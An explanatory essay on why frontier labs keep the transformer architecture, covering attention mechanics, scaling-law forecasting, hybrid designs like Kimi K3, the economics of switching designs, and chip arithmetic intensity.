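# Why frontier AI labs rarely adopt new model architectures, and what that means for safety

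## What a model architecture is, and what counts as a new one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its architecture is the fixed plan that specifies which operations it performs, in what order, and how information flows between them. Nearly every leading model in December 2026 uses some version of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Researchers have since designed many alternatives, several of which need much less computing power to process long texts. The largest models have used few of these alternatives, and only in combination with transformer layers.

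How odd it is that frontier labs rarely adopt new architectures depends on what counts as new. People in the field use "new architecture" for anything from a moved normalisation step to a network that generates text in an entirely different way, so it helps to know first what a standard transformer does.

### One token's path through a transformer

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. As an example, this section follows the token "it" in the text "Marie dropped the glass and it".

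The model looks up "it" in a table learned during training and gets a list of numbers called an embedding. In Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each embedding has 7,168 numbers, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). At this stage the embedding for "it" is the same in any sentence, so nothing connects the word with a glass. The embedding then passes through a stack of layers (93 in Kimi K3), each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

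Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's list the layer computes three further lists, called the query, the key and the value. To update "it", the layer multiplies the query of "it" with the key of each token so far, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, which keeps them in a moderate range, and converts them into weights that sum to one. The conversion, called softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The output is the weighted average of the values. If "glass" has most of the weight, the result for "it" is mostly information about the glass. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, write the operation for all tokens at once as

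Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole text and d_k is the length of a key. Each layer runs many copies of this side by side, with different learned matrices; the copies are called heads.

Full attention compares every query with every earlier key, so each head computes about 500,000 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of a million. This quadratic growth is the main thing designers of rival architectures want to eliminate.

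The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return the list to its original length. These matrices contain a large share of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Both parts add their output to the token's list rather than overwriting it, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Layer 60 can still use what layer 5 added, unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, the network compares the final list with a learned list for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax again. "Shattered" might get a probability of 40% and "broke" 25%. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next.

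Since each token draws only on the tokens before it, its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. Software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token. *When Architecture Becomes Infrastructure* (Yin, 2026) notes that the cache alone can exhaust a large GPU cluster at contexts of hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens.

In this arrangement, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text but never back down, which has consequences for safety. Layer 40 can use what the layers beneath it computed for earlier tokens, but its own results can reach layer 1 only if the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input to the next run. Models that work through a hard problem in text before answering use this route. The text they write is called the chain of thought, and a person can read it.

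### Architecture, training and scale

Training sets the values of the parameters, which the architecture leaves unspecified. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over trillions of tokens of text. At each position, the training program computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Post-training follows pretraining and includes practice on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards outputs that pass a test or that people prefer.

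Two models can share an architecture and still differ enormously. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) explains that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that drew wide attention in January 2025, has the same architecture as DeepSeek V3 from the month before and differs in its post-training. Models with nearly the same architecture can also differ greatly in scale. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as essentially a production version of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear, with one new component and 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 60 times the older model's 48 billion.

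Developers tend to change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what the architecture contributed. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) presents K3's successor as the same base with different post-training. But Moonshot also replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse ones, which compute attention over only part of the text, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. Moonshot's model team, Kimi, put K3's gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 at about 2.5 times and credited it to the structural changes "together with refined training and data recipes", but nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of the gain came from each.

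### A ladder of architectural change

It is useful to sort the changes that researchers have proposed by how much of the original plan they alter.

| Rung | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component change | One part gives way to a close relative | OLMo 2 |
| Sparse activation | The feed-forward layer splits into many experts, and only a few run for each token | DeepSeek V3 |
| Hybrid | Some layers keep full attention; the rest use something cheaper | Kimi K3 |
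| Full replacement of attention | No attention layers remain | xLSTM 7B |
| Recurrence through depth or time | Internal results go back through the layers without becoming text first | Ouro-Thinking 2.6B |
| Different text generation | The model fills in a whole passage in parallel instead of writing token by token | Mercury 2 |

Component changes are common. OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, places its normalisation steps (which keep the numbers in a stable range) after the attention and feed-forward parts, whereas most models place them before. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and the flagship models of 2025, developers also changed how models encode a token's position and made groups of attention heads share keys and values to shrink the KV cache. Raschka reviews these refinements and is still struck by how similar the models are.

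A mixture of experts, the design on the table's sparse-activation rung, is harder to classify. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each such layer, each a small feed-forward network. For each token, a router selects eight of them, and a ninth expert always runs. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. In an ordinary transformer, the computation per token grows in proportion to the model's size. Here it does not, so there is a fair case for calling this a new architecture. On the other hand, the experts are standard feed-forward networks, attention works as before, and information takes the same route through the stack. The classification matters because almost every flagship model is now a mixture of experts, as Yin observes. Anyone who counts the design as new will conclude that frontier labs change architecture readily and that there is little to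 explain.

Because the more interesting question is why the core of the transformer has lasted, a new architecture is best defined here as one that replaces attention in most layers or changes how computation passes from one step to the next. Anything smaller, such as a mixture of experts, is a component change.

Some hybrid models count as new architectures and others don't. In Google's Gemma 3, one layer in six uses full attention, and in the other five each token draws only on the nearest 1,024 tokens. Gemma 3 does not qualify as new because all of these layers still perform attention. Kimi K3 qualifies because three of every four layers replace standard attention, the mechanism named in the title of the 2017 paper, with Kimi Delta Attention. This is a form of linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of keeping a growing list of keys and values.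 K3 counts as new even though a transformer engineer would find most of it familiar, including the feed-forward layers, the token-by-token writing and the full-attention layer in every group of four. Classing it as a transformer would make it hard to exclude anything that departs less from the transformer than xLSTM does.

K3 also modifies the residual stream. Moonshot divides the 93 layers into eight blocks, and each layer computes weights over the outputs of the earlier blocks, whereas a standard transformer adds up all the earlier outputs. Raschka reports that this adds about 4% to training cost and 2% to inference cost, for a small but consistent improvement. This is a component change by the definition above, but it alters how information flows between layers, so a stricter reader could reasonably classify it as a larger change.

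The last three rungs involve designs that few large developers have taken up. xLSTM 7B is a recurrent network, which reads the text in order and updates a fixed-size state, without using attention. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times over a token before producing output. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) records its addition to a public collection of architecture diagrams in September. Meta's experimental COCONUT loops through time instead, feeding the network's internal numbers back in as the next input where an ordinary model would write a token. Inception's Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines many tokens at once.

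The rungs don't form a single scale, because a model can be new on one and conventional on another. Ouro uses the same classic attention as GPT-2, which is plainer than that of almost any other recent model, and only its loop is new. A diffusion model can likewise be built from transformer layers. A loop around conventional layers may matter more for safety than replacing attention entirely, because the loop lets information pass from late layers back to early ones without going through readable text.

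### Which designs the leading models use

As of December 2026, every leading general-purpose language model whose design is public uses attention in at least some of its layers and generates its output one token at a time. Some models replace attention in most layers, and one of them ranks near the top, but they are still a minority. Linear attention dates from 2020, and the first very large models built mainly on it took about another five years to appear.

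*What comes after transformers?* (2024) had already described the vast majority of models as still using the "old" design of 2017. Fichtl and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, then checked this systematically on the leaderboards of Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of competing models and vote for the better one. As of 2 October 2025, they knew of no model in the top ten with an alternative architecture. The only one they found in the top thirty was MiniMax-Text-01, a hybrid with full attention in every eighth layer, and it appeared only on the web development leaderboard.

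For smaller models, the survey compared published benchmark scores, with more mixed results. Among models of one to two billion parameters, the hybrid Samba scored 72.9 on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, against 65.0 for the slightly smaller transformer Qwen2.5. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Samba scored 48.0 against Qwen2.5's 60.9. The survey had no attention-free model to compare in the range from 14 to 70 billion parameters. Its two hybrids in that range scored far lower than transformers on MMLU: Griffin scored 49.5 against 79.7 for a Qwen transformer of the same size, and Jamba, with 52 billion parameters, scored 67.4 against 86.1 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. These gaps are weak evidence about architecture because, as the survey warns, training data differed from model to model, and Griffin was trained on comparatively little.

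In a May 2026 update, Fichtl and colleagues report that hybrids had climbed into the top five on the web development leaderboard and the top twenty on the text leaderboard. They cite Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Google's Gemma 4, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4. However, all four combine full or compressed attention with attention over part of the text. This makes them hybrids by the survey's definition but component changes by the narrower definition above, so they depart less from earlier models than the word "hybrid" suggests.

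Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, broke with this pattern. It uses linear attention in most of its layers, and it came second on a major index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a year after the survey found no such model in the top ten of another. It scored 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It ranked lower on Agent Arena, which scores models on real working sessions, coming first among models with downloadable weights but thirteenth overall, according to 问舟. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, which uses attention throughout, 177 days behind. We can't safely credit the hybrid design with that difference, because the two companies' training differs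 in many other ways.

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* gives a broader count, covering the 138 published designs in the collection of diagrams mentioned above. Only one, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention, and it is a small model by current standards. Another 31, a little over a fifth of the total, are hybrids that pair attention with linear-attention or recurrent layers. The count is rough. It includes models as old as GPT-2, so the share of hybrids among recent releases is higher. It also counts some architecture choices more than once, since Ember-1 inherits its architecture from Kimi K3, and BTL-3 is only a small add-on to one of Alibaba's Qwen models (Raschka, 2026, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*). The collection is also limited to the models one writer chose to draw.

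No single attention mechanism has taken over among the large published models. Yin sorts the flagship models of early 2026 into linear hybrids such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5, models with sparse or compressed attention such as GLM-5, and models that use full attention. Moonshot was in the last group with Kimi K2.5, before it built K3. Several companies are therefore revising the attention layer, but none of them has given up attention.

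### Undisclosed designs

All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their designs, and the companies with the strongest models mostly do not. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. The survey from Munich has the same gap. It reported that no top-ten model was "known" to use an alternative, but outsiders would not normally know which architecture a closed model uses.

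Some of the apparent conservatism may therefore be secrecy. A company reveals little by admitting that it uses an ordinary transformer, but it has a strong reason to hide a new design that saves it a lot of money. So silence from a closed lab is weaker evidence of an ordinary design than silence from a lab that routinely publishes.

There is some reason to think that the hidden designs are not very exotic. Yin considers ordinary architectures consistent with the serving costs and response speeds of closed models, but concedes that this is an assumption, not an observation. The closed models' short lead is also weak evidence, because a gap of only about three months to the best open model would be surprising if one of them had an architecture several times better than the published ones. But the gap also reflects differences in data, computing power and post-training, so it could easily include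 a moderate architectural advantage.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how little information outsiders have about a frontier model's architecture. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Two days before the launch, The Information had reported, citing inside sources, that the model uses recurrent depth, meaning it is a looped transformer. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still wrote of "architecture rumors" a week later. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a translation of Raschka's essay by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limits how deep the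 computation can be but leaves open whether the layers loop, because a short stack run several times can be as deep as a tall stack run once.

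## Predictable scaling as a reason to keep a known design

A frontier developer can run thousands of small experiments but only a few full-size training runs, so it has to design a large run mainly from the results of small ones. This favours the transformer, because developers have trained transformers at every size for years and know fairly well how the loss falls as the model grows. They would have to learn this again for a new architecture, and the large run itself would be the most expensive part of learning it.

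### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Developers make these forecasts with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave it the form that most people now use:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model becomes, because text is never fully predictable. A sets how much loss a small model adds to E, and B sets how much a short training run adds. The exponents a and b set how quickly these added losses shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.34, for example, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the second term by a little more than half.

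To find the five constants, the developer trains a few dozen small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, records the final loss of each, and fits the formula to the results. Suppose the fit gives E = 1.7, A = B = 400, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 (round numbers, for illustration). A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should reach a loss of 1.7 + 0.35 + 0.52 = 2.57. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens should reach 1.7 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94. The larger model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 14%, compared with about 8% for the smaller one.

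Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token, so the small run needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs and the large one 5.9 × 10^23, nearly 5,000 times as many. From the forecast, the developer can estimate how good a model the money should buy. The developer can also use it to detect faults during the large run, because if the loss drifts well above the predicted curve, something has probably broken.

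The leading labs still work this way. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss "can be used to forecast the strength of a model after its pretraining". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposes loss as a common yardstick between developers. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A new design could therefore reach its forecast loss exactly and still produce a disappointing finished model.

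Even for transformers, researchers needed two attempts to get the scaling law right. The first widely used version, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues in 2020, led developers to spend too much of their extra computing power on bigger models and too little on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount the reasons later researchers found for the error: the test models were too small, the parameter count left out the embeddings, and the warm-up at the start of training was the same length in every run. They estimate that a developer who followed the old advice at 2023 budgets would have used 3.7 times as much computing power as necessary. Those mistakes look ordinary, and the first scaling law for a new architecture could easily contain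 similar ones.

### A lower curve or a steeper curve

A better architecture can save a fixed proportion of the computing power at every scale, or a proportion that grows with scale. When loss minus the irreducible loss is plotted against computing power, with logarithmic scales on both axes, each design's results fall roughly on a straight line. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a shift of the curve to the left by some factor, called the compute efficiency gain. This factor is the same at every scale if the new design's line is parallel to the old one, and grows with scale if the new line is steeper.

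*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the second case with invented numbers for mixture of experts: a 1.1x gain in a run of 10^20 FLOPs and a 4x gain in a run of 10^25 FLOPs. A developer who tested it only at the smaller scale would probably not adopt it.

Small experiments often can't show whether a new design has a better scaling exponent or just saves a fixed fraction of computing power. Suppose an existing design has an excess loss (the loss above the irreducible part) of 1.000 at 10^18 FLOPs, which falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.10. Design X has the same excess loss at 10^18 FLOPs but an exponent of −0.11. Design Y has the old exponent but needs 21% less computing power to reach any given loss.

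| Excess loss | Existing design | Design X (steeper) | Design Y (parallel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10^18 FLOPs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| At 10^19 FLOPs | 0.794 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Computing power the existing design needs to match a run of 10^25 FLOPs | 1 × | 5 × | 1.26 × |

X and Y look identical at 10^19 FLOPs. They differ by 0.023 at 10^18, but a poorly chosen learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters) can hide a gap of that size. Yet in a large run, one design gives the same improvement as using five times the computing power, and the other gives the same improvement as using about a quarter more.

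This makes tuning a serious obstacle. For transformers, developers have rules called μP for carrying a learning rate over from a narrow model to a wide one. Researchers are still extending these rules to models that combine attention with state-space layers, a modern kind of recurrent layer. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) lists several gaps in the earlier theory. The theory assumed that the rest of the network already followed μP, and nobody had tested how the two kinds of layer interact. The theory also covered the case where both the layer and its state grow without limit, but the standard version of Mamba, the best-known state-space model, keeps its state size at 16 whatever the width. So when a scaled-up hybrid performs badly, the cause may be a bad learning rate rather than the architecture, and the developer has less theory than usual for telling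 them apart.

### Comparisons of architectures by scaling curve

The clearest example of a steeper curve is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM as the main design. The LSTM is a recurrent network from 1997 that carries a memory from one token to the next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues compared the two in their 2020 paper and found that the transformer's advantage grew with model size, largely because the LSTM made little use of text more than about a hundred tokens back.

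Gundlach and colleagues measured this gap with modern methods. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuned the learning rate for each family, and fitted a line to the best results. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The transformer also had component changes from after 2017, so the original design's advantage at the smallest scale must have been lower than 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs as the usual budget of a notable model in 2023, though the largest runs that year far exceeded it. Extending the lines to that budget gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers.

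That last figure is an extrapolation from tiny models over several orders of magnitude. It also depends on the LSTM being about as good as it can get. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs and concede that thorough tuning could narrow the gap. They add that working out how to scale transformers took the field many years, and that other architectures might need a similar effort. This is a reason to distrust any comparison in which one side has had years of tuning and the other a few weeks, which describes most tests of new architectures. (LSTMs had another handicap besides their slope, since they process tokens one after another and trained slowly on the available chips.)

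In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google (2022) compared ten designs, including one that repeats the same layers, one with linear attention and one with no attention. The best design changed with scale, so a developer can choose the wrong design for a large model even if its small experiments are perfectly accurate.

More recent comparisons favour hybrids, and the most careful of them suggests a lower curve rather than a steeper one. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer related to the one in Kimi K3. They replaced the layers that attended only to nearby text and kept the full-attention layers. The training data and most of the settings stayed the same, and the two models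 trained at about the same speed. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on a collection of web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer.

Merrill and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to smaller models, from 60 million to 760 million parameters. The hybrid had a lower B, while its exponents were indistinguishable from the transformer's. In the worked example above, with b at 0.28, lowering B by only 11% saves 35% of the tokens. But if the exponents really are equal, the percentage saved stays about the same however large the run becomes.

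*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reaches a compatible result by fitting curves for a modernised transformer and several hybrids and comparing their irreducible losses. The transformer's is 1.82, almost the same as the hybrids', so it would eventually catch up with unlimited data, but it converges more slowly. The two papers differ on the reason. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can express some formal problems, related to running code, that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can express alone, and argue that this is why hybrids learn more efficiently. The 2025 paper reports no theoretical gap between what its hybrids and a transformer of equal size can express. A developer with a finite budget doesn't need to resolve this disagreement, because slower convergence costs money whether or not the transformer would eventually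 catch up.

A bigger problem is that these experiments are much smaller than frontier runs. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), which compares transformers, Mamba and hybrids of up to 3 billion parameters, stops at 4 × 10^20 FLOPs. The large Olmo Hybrid run used about 2.5 × 10^23, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. A frontier run of 10^26 FLOPs would be 400 times larger than that, and 250,000 times larger than the biggest run in the 2025 comparison. Merrill and colleagues write that the field has no consensus on whether hybrids justify the cost and risk of switching. Straight after pretraining, their hybrid had a lower loss than the transformer and did better at mathematics, but it scored 17.1 on coding tasks against the transformer's 19.6. The deficit disappeared after a further stage of training, but a lab that had judged the design by its coding score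 before that stage might have dropped it.

### When a switch pays

How much confidence a developer needs before it switches depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose that a run costs $500 million and that a new design could reach the same loss for 20% less. If the design fails, the developer finds out halfway through and loses $250 million. Switching costs $50 million in either case, for new software and extra tests. With p as the probability of success, the switch pays on average if

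100p > 250(1 − p) + 50

This simplifies to 350p > 300, so p must be above about 86%. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in a design that nobody has trained at full size. The threshold is high mostly because of the risk of failure, and it would still be 71% if switching cost nothing.

Other figures give very different answers.

| Change to the example | The switch pays if | Minimum p |
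|---|---|---|
| No change | 100p > 250(1 − p) + 50 | 86% |
| The design saves only 10% | 50p > 250(1 − p) + 50 | Never pays |
| Failure also delays a product, at a cost of $200 million | 100p > 450(1 − p) + 50 | 91% |
| The design saves 35% | 175p > 250(1 − p) + 50 | 71% |
| The developer stops a failing run after a tenth of it | 100p > 50(1 − p) + 50 | 67% |
| The 20% saving recurs in three runs | 300p > 250(1 − p) + 50 | 55% |
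| A 35% saving, three runs and an early stop | 525p > 50(1 − p) + 50 | 17% |

The 35% is the token saving Merrill and colleagues measured, so it is a reasonable guess for a good hybrid if the gain persists at scale. The last row shows that a patient developer with good monitoring should sometimes bet on a design that will probably fail. The calculation leaves out lower running costs after training, which are often a hybrid's main attraction and would lower every threshold in the table.

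A reliable pilot run helps even more. Suppose a $20 million pilot shows whether the design will work before the developer pays for the switch. Before subtracting the pilot's cost, a success is worth $50 million (the $100 million saving minus the switching cost). A failure costs only the $20 million pilot, so the project has a positive expected return if the probability of success, p, is above 40%.

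If scaling laws worked equally well for every architecture, they would make switching easier, because a developer could forecast the new design's large run as confidently as the old one's. Predictability therefore favours the transformer only to the extent that pilots of new designs are less trustworthy. Tay and colleagues give one reason to think they are. MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the hybrid MiniMax-Text-01, also later found weaknesses in hybrids that had not shown up at smaller scale. But every successful large hybrid makes the next pilot easier to interpret, so the threshold for switching should fall over time. It should fall fastest for designs close to those that others have already scaled, such as Kimi K3's.

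### Fast progress on a stable architecture

Progress has sped up while developers have kept the same architecture, though one might expect it to slow down if architecture mattered a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a commenter there notes that the very strongest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

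AI researchers, however, use "algorithmic" for everything except the amount of computing power, including the choice of data, the optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into parameter changes) and post-training. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also credits better algorithms for much of the recent gain. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report on his remarks in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, explains them in terms of more efficient training methods. How much of the total gain comes from architecture is a separate question, and the published answers seem contradictory at first.

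| Study | Period | Gain from architecture or model design | Share of all algorithmic gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About nine years to 2023 | 7 × from the transformer | About 20% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | 352 × from the transformer | 72% |
| Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 | 3.7 × from all model changes | About 34% |

The shares are calculated on the logarithm of the gain, so that successive improvements add up instead of multiplying. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) derives its figure from a statistical model of 103 transformers and 127 other models that estimates the loss each kind should reach with the same size and data. It warns that 7 may be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues quote that study's estimate as 60, not 7, which would double the share to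 about 41%. Their own 72% depends on the steep extrapolation from tiny models described above.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They paired each year's typical open model recipe, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, with each year's best public training text, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOPs. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain, measured on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The gain from better models includes optimisers and initial settings as well as architecture, so the share from architecture alone is smaller.

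Most of the disagreement comes from the year in which each study starts. A study that begins in 2012 includes the very large gain from switching to the transformer, while one that begins in 2019 excludes it and finds that developers have since made most of their measurable gains outside the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the post-2017 component changes they tested barely affected the slope of the scaling curve. Progress can therefore be fast while the architecture stays stable, because the architecture made its large contribution early.

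Patel and Han caution against concluding that model research hardly matters. They think its main achievement was preventing the instabilities and memory shortages that would have stopped larger runs, which a comparison at 10^19 FLOPs can't measure. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, in which case the figure of 12 would be lower at frontier scale.

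Part of the apparent speed may also come from how progress is measured. If one design has a steeper scaling curve than another, its advantage grows each year simply because training runs get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over transformers stays at a factor of two. This can't explain much of the labs' recent pace, though. Davidson guesses that companies compare each new model with the scaling curve of their own algorithms from a year or so earlier, and computing power grows too little in that time to add much to the measured improvement.

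Fast progress elsewhere is a reason to keep the existing architecture. At sixfold a year, ordinary algorithmic progress delivers a 20% saving in about six weeks and a 35% saving in about three months. If moving to a hybrid takes a developer's best engineers three months, and they could have kept up the usual pace on data and training instead, the developer gains nothing in training efficiency even if the hybrid works as promised. Only a much larger advantage, or one that grows with scale, would clearly justify the interruption.

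The closed labs may already have found a new architecture. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that since about February the loss has fallen seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Better data, larger runs or a new architecture could each produce this acceleration, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

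Small experiments are a poor way to find designs whose advantages appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms may even perform worse in small runs and help only in large ones. All developers have to screen ideas in inexpensive small runs, so they will tend to reject these algorithms. The stability of the architecture is therefore only modest evidence that nothing much better exists, and the few developers that can afford to test a doubtful design in a large run are best placed to find out.

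## How well a design fits the available chips

A scaling curve shows how much computation a design needs to reach a given loss. But developers pay for chip time, and two designs that need the same amount of computation can take very different amounts of chip time. Modern AI chips multiply large matrices far faster than they do anything else, so a design made of other operations leaves most of the chip idle.

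### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, "not because the idea is superior to alternative research directions". This implies that some other idea would have done better on different chips.

Hooker's hardware lottery is a much stronger claim than that efficiency on real chips is a merit. A developer with a fixed budget is right to prefer a design that trains three times faster, and that choice doesn't imply that a better design lost. People often use Hooker's term for the weaker claim. For example, the chip startup Etched said in its 2024 launch statement that it believed in the hardware lottery, which it explained as the fastest and cheapest models winning. That would be true in almost any market.

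Hooker's best example is the neural network. Most of the algorithms behind deep learning existed by 1989, but ordinary processors (CPUs) handled matrix products badly because data had to pass through a single narrow channel to memory. Graphics chips (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and animation, were much better at them. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Because the same idea did so much better on different hardware, this is strong evidence of a hardware lottery. Hooker concedes that it is usually hard to say whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware, and there is no comparable evidence for any rival of the transformer.

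### Arithmetic intensity

How well a computation suits a chip depends largely on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Every chip has a maximum rate of calculation and a maximum rate of moving data. If a computation's intensity is lower than the ratio of the first rate to the second, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

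Take the product of two matrices with n rows and n columns, in 16-bit numbers (two bytes each). Each of the n² entries in the result needs n multiplications and about n additions, which makes 2n³ operations in total. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, so it moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes. For n = 4,096, the intensity is

2n³ / 6n² = n/3 ≈ 1,365 operations per byte

Now take a simple recurrent update, which multiplies each number in a stored state by a decay factor and adds a new input:

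new state = decay × old state + input

For each number, the chip performs two operations, reads three values and writes one. It therefore performs two operations for every eight bytes it moves, or 0.25 per byte, however large the state is. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the same figure for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin, its current data-centre GPU, list 4,000 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 trillion bytes per second. Rubin must therefore do about 208 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to reach its full computing speed. The table applies these rates to the matrix product and to an update of a state with 4,096 × 4,096 numbers.

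| | Matrix product | State update |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 34 million |
| Bytes moved | 101 million | 134 million |
| Operations per byte | 1,365 | 0.25 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 34 microseconds | 0.3 microseconds |
| Time to move the data | 5 microseconds | 7 microseconds |

The update involves only 1/4,096 as much arithmetic as the matrix product but takes about a fifth as long. Faster memory would solve only part of the problem, because Rubin's matrix units can't do this kind of work. Its ordinary units perform 130 trillion 32-bit operations per second, while its matrix units perform 16-bit operations about 31 times faster. On the A100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020, the matrix units were 16 times faster than the ordinary ones, so the penalty for avoiding matrix products has roughly doubled.

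Programmers can speed up a state update by keeping the state on the chip between steps, which avoids most of the traffic to main memory. The intensity of a matrix product also depends on its shape. NVIDIA's guide gives figures for a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The layer performs 315 operations per byte of memory traffic when the chip processes 512 examples together, but only 1 when it processes a single example, because the chip must then read the entire weight matrix to use each weight once.

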